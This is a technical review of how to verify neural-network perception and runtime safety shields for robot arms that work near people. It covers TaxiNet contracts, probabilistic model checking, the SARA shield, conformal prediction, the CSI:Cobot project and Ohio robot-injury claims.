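Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates a taxiing plane's position and direction from a camera image. The plane must stay within 8 m of the centre line and must not turn more than 35° away from it. In a coarse model with nine possible outputs, three are safe when the plane is on the right of the taxiway and pointing further right. Two of these three are wrong, since one places the plane in the middle and the other estimates that it is pointing straight ahead. Both errors are harmless because the controller still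 turns the plane left.

An offline test built on this assumption would accept those two errors and reject the six dangerous outputs, whereas an ordinary accuracy score would count all eight as equally wrong. Similarly, a hand detector's 3 cm position error may be harmless if the arm still brakes. Offline tests should therefore assess errors by their effect on the closed loop.

The upper right part of the rule is the difficult one, because Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the real camera and network always satisfy the assumption. They propose checking the network's outputs during operation, or using the assumption for testing and training. For the plane, they could state the assumption in terms of the outputs alone, because the modelled plane starts in a known position and moves only as the controller commands.

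That doesn't work with a person, who may reach in at any moment. In the conveyor model, two consecutive "no hand" outputs are never enough to guarantee safety while the arm is running, because a hand may just have crossed the line. For the outputs alone to guarantee safety, the detector would have to report a hand within the first two images after every restart, whether or not one is there, and the arm would hardly ever move. The assumption for a collaborative application therefore has to refer to the hand's actual position, and checking it requires a second sensor or labelled recordings.

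### Replacing perception with measured rates

If nobody can prove the contract, an engineer can still estimate how often the network breaks it. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to calculate the probability that a system meets its specification from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each output for each true situation. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses such tables to replace TaxiNet and its camera with a compact probabilistic model.

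Let α(s, y) be the share of images taken in state s for which the network outputs y. The controller g turns the output into a command, and the physical system f turns the state and the command into the next state. The probability of moving from s to s′ in one step is then

$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y:\ f(s,\,g(y))\,=\,s'} \alpha(s,y)$$

The model checker needs only these probabilities, so the size of the network doesn't matter. All the data come from an offline test, which has to give a separate rate for each state because the rates can differ a great deal. In one TaxiNet model, the network located the plane correctly in 96% of images when the plane was in the middle of the taxiway, but in only 32% when the plane was on the left. In the other 68%, it reported that the plane was in the middle.

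This is an important qualification to Adigun and colleagues' argument against offline approaches. A fixed set of images can't contain the operator's response to a particular network's mistakes, but a tester can use a model of the loop to work out which situations those mistakes lead to. The tester then needs images from each of those situations, including ones in which the arm partly covers the hand. In the conveyor cell, a tester could stage and photograph many of these situations with the arm switched off.

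### A person crossing three zones

Suppose a person walks towards an arm through three zones, and the detector checks for them once in each. The arm stops in time after any detection. An offline test gives detection rates of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. If misses in the three zones are independent, the chance that the person reaches the arm undetected is the product of the three miss rates.

| | Measured rate | Illustrative lower bound |
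|---|---|---|
| Detection in the outer zone | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Detection in the middle zone | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Detection in the inner zone | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Chance of no detection | 5 in 100,000 | about 4 in 10,000 |

The lower bounds allow for the limited number of test images. About 300 independent images per zone would give roughly these bounds, with 95% confidence that all three hold. Each bound is only two to five percentage points below the measured rate, but using the bounds instead of the measured rates makes the chance of no detection eight times higher. At 200 crossings an hour, that means one undetected crossing every 12 hours instead of every 100.

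Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use such bounds in a proof. They divide the distance to an obstacle into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each. They then widen the intervals to allow for changes in the rate within a bin, which they estimate by fitting a smooth curve to all the data. A model checker then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of staying safe across all rates within the intervals.

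They tested the method on emergency braking in the CARLA driving simulator, with a parked car as the obstacle and YOLO11 as the object detector. For the perception model, they recorded 181,000 detection results in 500 approaches at a steady 6 m/s. They then ran the complete system 500 times from 50 m away at 20 m/s, and the car crashed in 330 runs. With 95% confidence, its true collision probability was between 62% and 70%. The range calculated from the recorded data contained this whole interval for every bin width they tried. A simpler method that used the measured rates without confidence intervals never gave a range that contained the true value.

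Offline data predicted the outcome in the loop once Cleaveland and colleagues had combined them with a model of the braking and allowed for uncertainty. However, the guarantee assumes, without proof, that the widening covers the real change within each bin. The formula for the confidence intervals also treats the images as independent, but each approach supplied about 360 images of the same car in quick succession, so the intervals may be too narrow.

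### When misses are not independent

The assumption of independence is also the weakest part of the three-zone calculation, because misses often occur in bursts. Suppose that in 2% of crossings the person wears clothing the same colour as the floor, and that the detector misses these people in 50%, 40% and 30% of cases in the three zones. The overall detection rates can still be 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, but these crossings alone add 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 in 10,000, to the chance of no detection. The true chance is then about 24 times the calculated 5 in 100,000. This error is larger than the error from the limited number of images. If the tester doesn't know how the misses are related, the measured rates show only that the chance is at most 1 in 100, the miss rate of the inner zone.

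Watson and colleagues partly address this problem by building a separate perception model for each environmental condition. TaxiNet identified the plane's direction correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The researchers calculated the chance that the plane makes an error, by straying too far or turning too much, over two 20-step periods. The table gives the worst case for a plane that has at least a 90% probability of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead.

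| Lighting in the two periods | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One model for all images | 30.7% |

The single model overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark. Someone who relied on it might reject the system for daytime use, when it is fairly reliable, and approve it for use at night.

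The method can also bound the chance of an error when nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. If that chance is at most ε in each period, whatever the condition, it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k over k periods. To apply this rule, Watson and colleagues have to find a constraint on the starting positions that still holds at the end of each period. For TaxiNet with any mixture of light and dark, they proved the bound with ε = 0.306, so the chance of an error over five periods is at most 84%. They say such figures need to be "taken with a grain of salt", because the models are highly simplified.

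Separate models would fix the three-zone example if the tester recorded the colour of people's clothing. They still assume some independence, because Watson and colleagues take the network's output to depend only on the current condition and state. A detector that missed the last image for an unrecorded reason, such as a reflection, will probably miss the next one too. An engineer could include in the state whether the detector missed the previous image, then use video to estimate the miss rate after a miss and after a detection. This makes the model larger but requires no new theory.

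### Designing the controller around the detector's errors

Once the detector's error rates are part of the model, a program can also search for the controller that performs best despite those errors. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeepDECS. It uses neural network verification techniques to measure how uncertain the perception is, includes the result in Markov models, and generates controllers from them that are correct by construction.

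In the three-zone example, the choice is between a controller that stops the arm after a single detection and one that waits for detections in two of the three zones, to avoid false alarms. The comparison below assumes that the detector reports a person in 2% of images of an empty zone and that errors are independent.

| Rule for stopping | Person reaches the arm unnoticed | False stop in three empty images |
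|---|---|---|
| One detection | 5 in 100,000 | 5.9% |
| Two detections | 640 in 100,000 | 0.12% |

If the requirements allow at most one unnoticed person in 1,000 crossings and false stops in at most 1% of cases, neither rule meets both. The developer then knows before building anything that the cell needs a better detector or a different layout.

*Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) deals with a network that predicts whether a robot is about to collide. The probabilistic model checker PRISM chooses the controller's parameters to maximize the probability of safety within a time limit. The best controller can change when the network's performance changes, so the method then calculates a new confusion matrix from a window of data and chooses the parameters again.

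This could suit a system like the ARENA demonstrator, whose learned component keeps changing. But a confusion matrix requires the correct answer for every image, so somebody would have to keep labelling new images from the cell. Until enough have accumulated, the controller relies on outdated rates.

Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, combine controller design with falsification. They design a controller for a simple model of the perception, search a driving simulator for failures, and use the failures to improve the model. They repeat this until the search finds no failure within a fixed number of attempts. Despite the formal models involved, the final evidence for the simulated system is that a limited search found no failures, which has the same limitations as in Huck's experiments.

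### Scale and the behaviour of real people

A model checker has to consider every combination of states, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With three possible sideways positions for the plane, the TaxiNet controller and plane together had 99 states, and Păsăreanu and colleagues generated the assumption in less than 0.1 s. With 101 positions, there were 92,709 states and generating the assumption took 82 s. Watson and colleagues avoid some of this growth by analysing each condition once and combining the results. They needed about 80 s for all the TaxiNet conditions, while PRISM took 482 s to calculate a single sequence of 64 bright periods directly.

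An arm and a hand have many more positions than a plane on a taxiway. If each of an arm's six joints can be in 36 positions and the hand can be in any of a million 1 cm cubes, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations, not counting speeds. An arm that follows a fixed path with 200 positions reduces this to 200 million. A proof is therefore much more practical for a hand detector added to a programmed arm than for a learned control policy that can move the arm anywhere. A coarser grid also reduces the number of combinations, but the model must then assume the worst position within each cell, which can make a safe system look unsafe.

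Verification needs a model of how the operator moves, which more computing power would not provide. The plane and the cars in the perception studies obey known equations, apart from small disturbances, but no comparable equations exist for a person at a conveyor belt. An engineer can let the modelled operator choose the most dangerous movement up to a maximum speed, as in a worst-case search, so that the proof does not depend on how people react to the arm.

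But the worst case still covers only the behaviours included in the model. In the three-zone example, every person in the model walks through all three zones. If someone can lean over a barrier at the side and enter only the inner zone, the chance that the detector misses them is 1 in 100 instead of 5 in 100,000. With the lower bound, it is 3 in 100. Before relying on the proof, the engineer has to watch people at work in the cell to see whether anyone leans over the barrier, or build it too high to lean over.

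## Safety checks that run while the robot works

A large learned control policy is usually too complex to verify formally, but a runtime safety check makes that unnecessary. The policy proposes a movement, and a separate program, often called a shield, calculates every position that the person and the arm could reach before the arm stops. The robot makes the movement only if it could still stop safely afterwards.

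An object's reachable set is all the positions it could occupy within a given time. If a hand at a known point can't move faster than 2 m/s, its reachable set within 0.1 s is a sphere with a radius of 20 cm, plus the size of the hand. The robot arm's reachable set is much narrower because the arm's planned path is available to the program.

### One cycle of the SARA shield

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich developed the SARA shield for robot arms that work near people. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) adds the shield to a simulator in which robots use reinforcement learning to learn tasks such as handing over objects and lifting them together with a person. The policy chooses a new action about every 200 ms, and the shield makes 25 checks per action, one every 8 ms.

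1. The policy chooses an action, such as a new target position for the gripper, and the shield turns it into a planned path.
2. The shield takes the next 8 ms of this path and adds a braking movement that brings the arm to a complete stop.
3. From the latest measurements of the person's body parts, it calculates where each of them could be until the arm has stopped, and compares these regions with the space the arm will sweep through.
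4. If they don't overlap, the arm moves for 8 ms and the shield returns to step 2. If they do, the arm carries out the braking movement from the last successful check. It can continue along its path once a later check succeeds.

In its default mode, which implements speed and separation monitoring, the shield stops the arm before any contact. This makes handovers impossible, so a second mode slows the arm to 5 mm/s before it can touch the person. In both modes, the arm runs at full speed as long as the reachable sets do not overlap.

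The short steps let the arm work much closer to the person. The original shield, from Thumm and Althoff's *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), checked every 4 ms. With its braking limits, a joint at top speed needs about 225 ms to stop, so the shield has to rule out contact for 229 ms, in which a person moving at 2 m/s covers 0.46 m. With only one check per 200 ms action, it would have to rule out contact for 425 ms, in which the person covers 0.85 m. Hard braking matters even more, because with the gentler limits the arm uses for ordinary movements, stopping would take 1.13 s and the person could cover 2.3 m.

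### The guarantee and its assumptions

The guarantee comes from a proof by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. The shield allows a step only after checking it together with a complete stop that would follow, so the robot still has a verified way to stop after taking the step. It uses that stop if the next check fails, and gets a newer one if the check succeeds. The same reasoning applies after every step, however long the robot works.

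This argument does not depend on the policy. The guarantee covered even the first 5,000 actions in Thumm and Althoff's training runs, which were random. It would also cover a policy that commits to eight actions at once, because the shield can interrupt at any step. The compounding errors that make a policy's offline score a poor guide to its closed-loop performance could still make the arm slow or useless, but they could not make it hit anyone while the assumptions hold.

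The argument does depend on several facts about the person, the sensors and the arm:

- No part of the body moves faster than a fixed speed, 2 m/s in the original version. A hand that shoots out at 3 m/s covers 0.69 m in 229 ms instead of 0.46 m.
- The measured position is correct to within a known error. The shield enlarges the reachable set by this error, so a 3 cm mistake is harmless if the set allows for 5 cm. A hand that the sensor doesn't detect at all has no reachable set.
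- The measurement delay has a known limit. At 2 m/s, every 50 ms of delay adds 10 cm to the set.
- The arm follows its commands closely and brakes as modelled. A heavier workpiece than the engineer expected could break this assumption.

These are largely the quantities that determine the protective separation distance, which the shield in effect recalculates for every body part at each step. Treating a stopped robot as safe is also a choice, since a stopped arm can still hold a blade that somebody walks into.

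Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation. A robot arm had to reach random positions above a table while a simulated person, animated from a motion-capture recording, walked up and worked with a wrench. About 20% of attempts without the shield ended in a dangerous collision, compared with none of the 6,000 attempts in a training run with it. By the end of training, both versions reached the target in about 65% of attempts. With the shield, another 10% ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, and in most of the rest the person blocked the target until time ran out.

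In a second task, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. Late in training, the unshielded policy still collided in about a quarter of attempts, while the shielded one learned to go round the person. Collisions ended the unshielded policy's attempts early, so it rarely practised the detour.

The proof predicts zero collisions, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The person's position came directly from the simulator, and all the person's movements came from one recording, varied slightly in position and timing. The proof's assumptions were therefore much easier to satisfy than in a factory.

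### Allowing contact below an energy limit

Stopping before every possible contact takes a lot of time. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extends the shield so that the arm may keep moving if its kinetic energy on contact would be too low to cause injury. The limit depends on the body part, the shape of whatever touches it, and whether the part could be clamped. The last column below is an illustration for a moving mass of 4.3 kg, about the effective mass of the arm in one of the paper's tests.

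| Contact | Energy limit | Speed at 4.3 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, blunt surface | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Hand, sharp edge, free to recoil | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Hand, sharp edge, clamped | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |
| Face, blunt surface | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |

The draft of ISO 10218-2 that Thumm and colleagues worked from treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. At that speed, a 4.3 kg mass has 0.13 J of kinetic energy, more than six times the limit for a hand clamped under a sharp edge. They therefore don't treat this rule as a guarantee of safety.

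The shield can use the higher limits only if it rules out clamping. It can do this if the body part cannot reach the table or another fixed surface, if the gap between the arm and the surface stays wider than the body part, or if every point of the arm is moving away from the surface. It makes similar checks for clamping between two parts of the arm. If none of these conditions holds, the stricter limit applies.

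To measure how much safety rules slow a robot arm, researchers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They replayed the 30 recordings next to a simulated arm under different safety rules and measured how much of its path the arm completed, compared with an arm that had no safety rule.

| Safety rule (blunt gripper) | Path completed | Approximate time for the same path |
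|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 15 times as long |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 2.6 times |
| Shield that stops before contact | 59.2% | 1.7 times |
| Shield with energy limits, all contact treated as clamping | 82.3% | 1.2 times |
| Shield with energy limits and clamping detection | 92.6% | 1.1 times |

The people in these recordings were beside a stationary robot and might have behaved differently next to a moving one. A test on a real Schunk arm suggests that using a stationary robot made little difference to task time. With a person doing the tasks in its workspace, the arm completed 93.7% of its path under the energy limits and 55.9% under the rule that stops it before contact.

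The safety tests on hardware were narrower. In the clamping tests, the arm pressed body-part stand-ins on a certified force-measuring device, five times for each combination of five body parts and four gripper shapes, and no measurement exceeded its limit. In the free-contact tests, the arm struck a pendulum at different energy settings, and the pendulum never gained more energy than the setting allowed. The researchers entered the position of the "person" by hand in the clamping tests, so these tests show that the arm respects the energy limit when it is given the body part's position, but they don't test whether the system can detect that position.

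The method also assumes that people won't hurt themselves by moving into the arm, which matters when the tool is sharp. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg that strikes a stationary edge at 1.6 m/s has about 0.8 J of kinetic energy, twice the limit for a free contact, even though the arm has none. The framework also limits only the initial impact. For a hand that stays trapped, the researchers added a simple reaction triggered by a force sensor on the gripper, and they leave better methods to others.

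*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses the same kind of energy analysis in a factory deployment. It applies limits only for the hands, arms and torso, because the gripper stays above 0.9 m and the robot's working space stays below 1.2 m, which is under average head height. This is a sensible use of the layout, but it doesn't account for an operator who bends down to pick something up.

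### Predicting movement with conformal prediction

Most of the remaining caution comes from assuming that every body part could move at top speed in any direction. A network that predicts where the hand will go could shrink the reachable set, but only if the developer knows how far off its predictions may be. Conformal prediction calculates an error margin from the network's past errors, regardless of its internal structure.

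The developer runs the finished predictor on N recorded movements that it did not see in training and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. To tolerate a failure probability α, the margin r is the k-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 999 recorded reaches and α = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 12 cm, a tube of radius 12 cm around the predicted path contains the next reach with a probability of at least 99%. For a probability of at least 99.99%, the developer needs at least 9,999 recordings.

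This 99% guarantee is an average over all reaches. At 200 reaches an hour, it allows any two an hour to leave the tube. If one reach in a hundred is a sudden grab for a falling part, the tube could miss every grab and still have 99% coverage.

The guarantee also requires the new reach and the recorded ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. A robot that reacts to its own predictions can break this condition. Suppose the developer records the 999 reaches beside a slow arm that keeps its distance. The 12 cm margin then lets the arm work faster and closer to the operator, who starts to hesitate or pull back halfway, and the predictor makes larger errors. New recordings would give a new margin, which would change the arm's behaviour again.

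Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and illustrate it with a car and a pedestrian. They start with a margin large enough to be safe, for example 2 m, run the car, record how people respond, and then change the car's plan a little at a time. If q is the margin calculated from the latest recordings, a safe margin for the next plan is

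$$r_{\text{next}} = q + \beta \, \lVert \pi_{\text{next}} - \pi \rVert$$

where the last term is the largest change in the commands, and β limits how much a change in the commands can alter the person's path. With q = 12 cm, a change of 0.2 m/s² and an invented β of 0.5 m per m/s², the next margin is 22 cm.

The repair depends on knowing β, which exists only if people respond gradually. It does not exist if, for example, an operator keeps reaching when the robot arm moves at one speed but snatches the hand away when it moves slightly faster. The method's formula also requires about 15,000 new recordings after each change of plan for a 1% failure probability at 95% confidence, although a tighter statistical bound would need far fewer.

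Other fixes have similar limits. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) criticises margins based on recordings of people with no robot present, because these leave out how people react to a robot. It simulates that reaction instead, so its margin depends on how realistic the simulated people are. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) recalibrates repeatedly and reports success rates up to 9.6% higher than other conformal methods in simulations with two or three moving agents.

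Reachable sets based on an operator's top speed have wider margins, but they remain valid when the operator flinches, hesitates or learns to trust the arm, because the operator still cannot move faster than the assumed limit.

### When a network supplies the position

The most serious objection applies to both kinds of set, because both start from a measured position. Thumm and Althoff suggest motion capture, but few operators would wear its markers all day. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* notes that control methods of this type assume a fixed, well-placed sensor supplies the person's pose, and that researchers usually test them in simulation or with a single arm in a laboratory. If a camera and a neural network supply the pose instead and miss a hand at the belt, the shield does not protect that hand.

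Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) address this objection in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. Their system finds 13 joints of the body in camera images, predicts their positions up to 0.4 s ahead, and puts a conformal sphere around each. The SARA shield then uses these spheres as the person's reachable set. The spheres' median volume was 7.6 times smaller than under the assumption that the person can move at 2 m/s in any direction.

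They then estimated how often the system would let the arm hit someone:

$$\text{dangerous failures per hour} = N_h \times P(F) \times P(D \mid F)$$

Here N_h is the number of checks per hour, 900,000 at one every 4 ms. P(F) is the chance that at least one joint leaves its sphere, which was 1.3% on the test data. P(D | F) is the chance that such an error leads to dangerous contact. To estimate it, they placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated arm 265 billion times and counted four dangerous contacts. Multiplying the three gives about 1.8 dangerous contacts per ten million hours. They state an upper bound of 9.5 per ten million hours with 99.999% confidence, just under the common limit for collaborative applications of one per million hours.

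Without calibration, the network's own uncertainty estimates raised the bound to 0.016 dangerous contacts per hour, or one every 62 hours.

This is a clever way to avoid the three million failure-free hours that a direct test would need, but the result rests on little data. The 1.3% comes from one test subject, and all the simulated placements draw on 436 failed predictions. Thumm and colleagues also removed movements faster than 2 m/s from the test data. The random placements put a person in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour, whereas an operator at a conveyor belt might be there for most of the shift. If the risk grows in proportion to time in the path, a full hour there would raise the bound to about 25 in a million. The recorded people were not reacting to the arm, so the estimate leaves out the feedback that can invalidate a conformal margin.

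The system includes a monitor that detects images or movements unlike the training data. When the monitor flags an input, the system discards the pose and uses an earlier prediction instead, which reduced interruptions by 24%. In a test, the monitor separated pictures of tigers from pictures of people almost perfectly. But it caught only 2 of the 436 failed predictions. Most of the errors evidently occurred on inputs that resembled the training data, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs offers little protection against them. The earlier predictions also have no coverage guarantee of their own when reused.

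Certified sensors are a better-established solution. Thumm and Althoff note that their shield also works with light curtains, but with more cautious movements. A light curtain detects that somebody has crossed a line but can't track where they go next. A person moving at 2 m/s could be anywhere within 1 m of the curtain half a second later, and the shield has to account for all of those positions. If an operator works at the belt all day, the arm could hardly move at all.

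Redundancy helps if the sensors fail for different reasons. If two detectors each miss 1% of hands, and a fifth of each detector's misses come from a glove that neither can distinguish from the belt, both miss at least 20 hands in 10,000, compared with one if their misses were independent. A second camera with a similar network therefore adds much less than a sensor that works on another physical principle. The camera system of Thumm and colleagues has a single channel, and they state that the failure bound is necessary but not sufficient for certification. The system also assumes that exactly one person is present. In trials on a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it.

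### Keeping learning out of the safety function

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting learning to decisions where a mistake only wastes time. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* with a UR5e arm that put small packages into one of four boxes while an operator packed, inspected and refilled nearby. A separate function slowed the arm in steps as the operator came closer. A network learned from 90 minutes of recorded work to predict how much this function would slow the arm on the way to each box, and the robot chose the box with the smallest predicted slowdown. The network had no access to the function's rules and could not change them.

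When the arm could always choose any box, the method cut the average time per task by 25%, from 24.7 s with random choices to 18.6 s. When full boxes stayed in place until all four were full, the reduction was 19%. The method suits repetitive work. The operator had to press a button at the start of each operation to signal to the network which operation it was.

In simulation, networks trained on the wrong safety settings made the task 6% to 9% slower than the correctly trained one. A bad prediction sends the arm towards a box near the operator, where the safety function slows it down. An offline test of the network is therefore adequate, as with the object classifier in the conveyor cell, provided that the safety function is independent of the network. The network used a camera with skeleton tracking to locate the operator. If the safety function relied on the same camera, a single failure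 to detect the operator could make both fail.

### Harms that distance does not measure

A shield prevents only the harms its model covers, and most models cover the robot's arm and the person's body. If the gripper holds a long metal strip, a check on the arm alone can pass even when the strip would hit someone. *VLPSA* (2026) extends the check to the whole arm and the object in its grip, updating the protected shape when the robot picks something up. It works with vision-language-action models, which are learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Like the SARA shield, it leaves the policy unchanged.

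It is harder to protect people from a dropped part, because stopping the arm doesn't affect a part already in the air. A 1 kg part that falls 1 m lands with 9.8 J, 20 times the energy limit for a blunt impact on the hand. If the gripper was moving sideways at 2 m/s, the part travels 0.9 m sideways before it lands, so it can hit someone beyond the arm's reach. Emergency braking can also shake a part loose from a suction gripper. Engineers have to address this risk through the gripper's holding force, a guard or a lower speed.

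Some hazards don't depend on the robot's distance from a person. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) considers a robot that handles conductive objects near battery terminals. Touching either terminal alone may be harmless, but an object that bridges both causes a short circuit. The check therefore has to evaluate the two contacts together. Keeping objects a minimum distance from each terminal would prevent the short circuit, but it would also prevent useful work at both terminals.

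The developer must also know about a hazard to include it. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Raghunathan (2026) uses a vision-language model to name the hazard at the start of a task and a learned detector to locate it. A filter then keeps the arm away. An engineer doesn't have to list every hazard in advance, but the safety check again depends on learned components. If the model doesn't recognise a knife, or somebody puts one down after the task has started, the filter won't keep the arm away from it.

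## Trials with people, factory demonstrators and accident records

Proofs, simulations and runtime checks rely on assumptions about people, such as how fast they move, which mistakes they make, and whether they still behave as they did when they were recorded. To check these assumptions, researchers need evidence from people working alongside real robots. They can run trials and demonstrators, which should not injure anyone, or study past accidents that caused injuries.

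### What a trial with volunteers can measure

A trial can't expose volunteers to an arm that might injure them, so researchers measure substitutes for danger, such as how close people come, how quickly they react or how safe they feel. Some trials have a different purpose. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Confident Safety Integration for Cobots*, a project summary from the University of York, lists a manufacturing experiment by Eimontaite, Cameron and colleagues (2022) on people working with a robot. Dynamic graphical instructions improved the participants' attitudes and shortened the task. Both results are useful to a factory, but neither is evidence of safety, because an operator who feels better about the robot may move more calmly or may stop watching it.

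The number of recorded movements can make a trial look larger than it is. Suppose 30 volunteers make 50 reaches each, and none of the 1,500 reaches is dangerous. If the reaches were independent, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 500 is dangerous. But they probably aren't independent, because someone who is careful in one reach is likely to be careful in the rest. If the tester counts people instead of reaches, the trial shows only that fewer than about one operator in ten would do something dangerous in that situation. The runtime checks of Thumm and colleagues were tested with even fewer people, six in one study and one in the other.

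A short trial also cannot show changes that take months. Suppose that in an operator's first week, a hand is close to the arm in 5% of images, and the detector misses 5% of those hands and 0.8% of the others. Its overall miss rate is 1.0%. After three months without an incident, the operator trusts the arm, and a hand is close to it in 20% of images. The same detector's overall miss rate rises to 1.6%, and misses close to the arm are four times as frequent.

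These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two different problems with old recordings. The first is that the operator may now work at a different distance from the robot. If the tester has measured the miss rate at each distance, the old recordings are enough to predict the new overall rate once somebody has observed how close the operator now works. The second is that the operator may have started doing something new, such as reaching under the arm instead of waiting for it to pass, and the old recordings can't be used to predict the miss rate for that.

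To measure adaptation properly, researchers would have to observe the same operators for weeks and compare them with a group whose robot behaves differently. Without that second group, they couldn't tell whether operators come closer because they trust the robot or because they have become better at the task.

A virtual-reality trial can safely include a detector that fails, because the arm can hit only the participant's virtual body. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists a project that built virtual-reality tools for evaluating collaborative cells. However, participants know that the arm can't hurt them and may take risks that they would avoid in a factory. Such trials are probably more useful for studying how people reach and turn than how much they trust the arm.

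### The CSI:Cobot project

CSI:Cobot, the project behind the York summary, set out to show how manufacturers could justify removing the cage around a robot. It used two case studies and, unusually, worked on most of the loop at once. Its researchers developed digital twins for safety analysis, a neural network that finds and tracks people and robots in camera images, and safety controllers that switch the robot between operating modes. The simulated spot-welding cell of Lesage and Alexander and the verified controllers of Gleirscher, Calinescu and their colleagues both came from this project.

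The researchers relied heavily on digital twins because Covid-19 restrictions limited their access to physical facilities, but they demonstrated their safety techniques both virtually and physically. In the last phase, they worked with the Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator for industrial robot safety, to bring the methods closer to industrial use.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy lists methods, tools and demonstrations as technical outcomes, but no rate of missed people or late stops in the physical cell. This omission matters most for the connection between the camera and the controller, which a proof about the controller alone does not cover. Testing that connection requires running the complete cell, counting how often the detector loses a person, and recording what the controller does each time.

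A short trial of a demonstrator can put a useful upper limit on its failure rate. If people approach the arm 300 times and it always stops in time, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one approach in 100, provided that the approaches are independent and resemble normal work. At 200 approaches an hour, the trial takes an hour and a half. The result would be far too weak to certify a safety function, but it would be more informative than a successful demonstration with no count of the attempts.

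CSI:Cobot also covered deliberate interference, which most work on collaborative safety leaves out. The project modelled security threats and developed ways to detect intrusions and continuously check who is using the robot. One of its papers, by Almohamade, Clark and Law, examined how an impostor could pass the identity check by mimicking a user's behaviour.

Where a demonstration takes place affects what it can show. In the European project that built the virtual-reality tools, the initial demonstrator for SOFITEC, an aircraft-parts manufacturer, was at the research centre Tecnalia. Engineers at a research centre usually know what the robot will do next and where its stop button is, but a temporary worker on a first shift may know neither.

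Companies' own figures need similar care. Suppose a company announces 10,000 hours of factory work without an injury, but a person was within the robot's reach for only 1% of that time. That leaves 100 hours of shared work. Having no injuries in 100 hours shows, with 95% confidence, only that injuries occur less than about once in 33 hours of shared work. An outsider can't do this calculation unless the company publishes the shared hours, and can't trust the result unless someone independent has checked how the company counted injuries.

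### What injury records count

Accident records include the untrained, hurried and careless behaviour that trials leave out. The largest set of robot-related injury claims so far comes from Ohio. For *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the state insurer's records for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "machine vision". Three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matching claims and kept 1,076.

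Most injuries were minor. In 85% of claims, the worker was off work for no more than seven days. One worker died, and six were left permanently unable to work. Contact with objects or equipment accounted for 58% of claims, overexertion for 21%, and falls, slips and trips for 11%. A perfect hand detector would have prevented few of the injuries in the last two groups, which include strained backs from lifting robot parts. Even the contact injuries include 165 in which the worker struck an object or equipment, rather than being struck by it.

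Suresh and colleagues report that 76% of the claims involved collaborative applications. The reviewers had only one to three sentences about each accident to code from, so the figure is much less certain than it looks as evidence about robots that share a workspace with people.

| Feature | Yes | No | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative application | 815 | 34 | 227 |
| Robot outside a cage | 336 | 150 | 590 |
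| Robot powered at the time | 522 | 202 | 352 |

Only 336 claims definitely involved an uncaged robot, so in at least 479 of the 815 "collaborative" claims the robot was in a cage or the reviewers couldn't tell. The reviewers also counted assembly, material handling, inspection and welding as examples of collaborative applications, so a worwho loaded parts into a conventional welding robot might have qualified. Ohio's manufacturers had 68 robot-related claims in 2001 and 23 in 2020, so many of the injuries also happened years before ISO/TS 15066 appeared in 2016. The 76% is therefore better read as the share of accidents in which someone was working with a robot in some way, not as a measure of how dangerous collaborative applications are.

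Total claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, which Suresh and colleagues take as possible evidence that safety standards worked. They may be right, but they had no reliable employee numbers and so could not calculate injury rates. The rate per robot would have fallen by about 75% if the number of robots in Ohio had doubled, but the rate per hour of exposure would have hardly changed if people had spent half as much time near robots.

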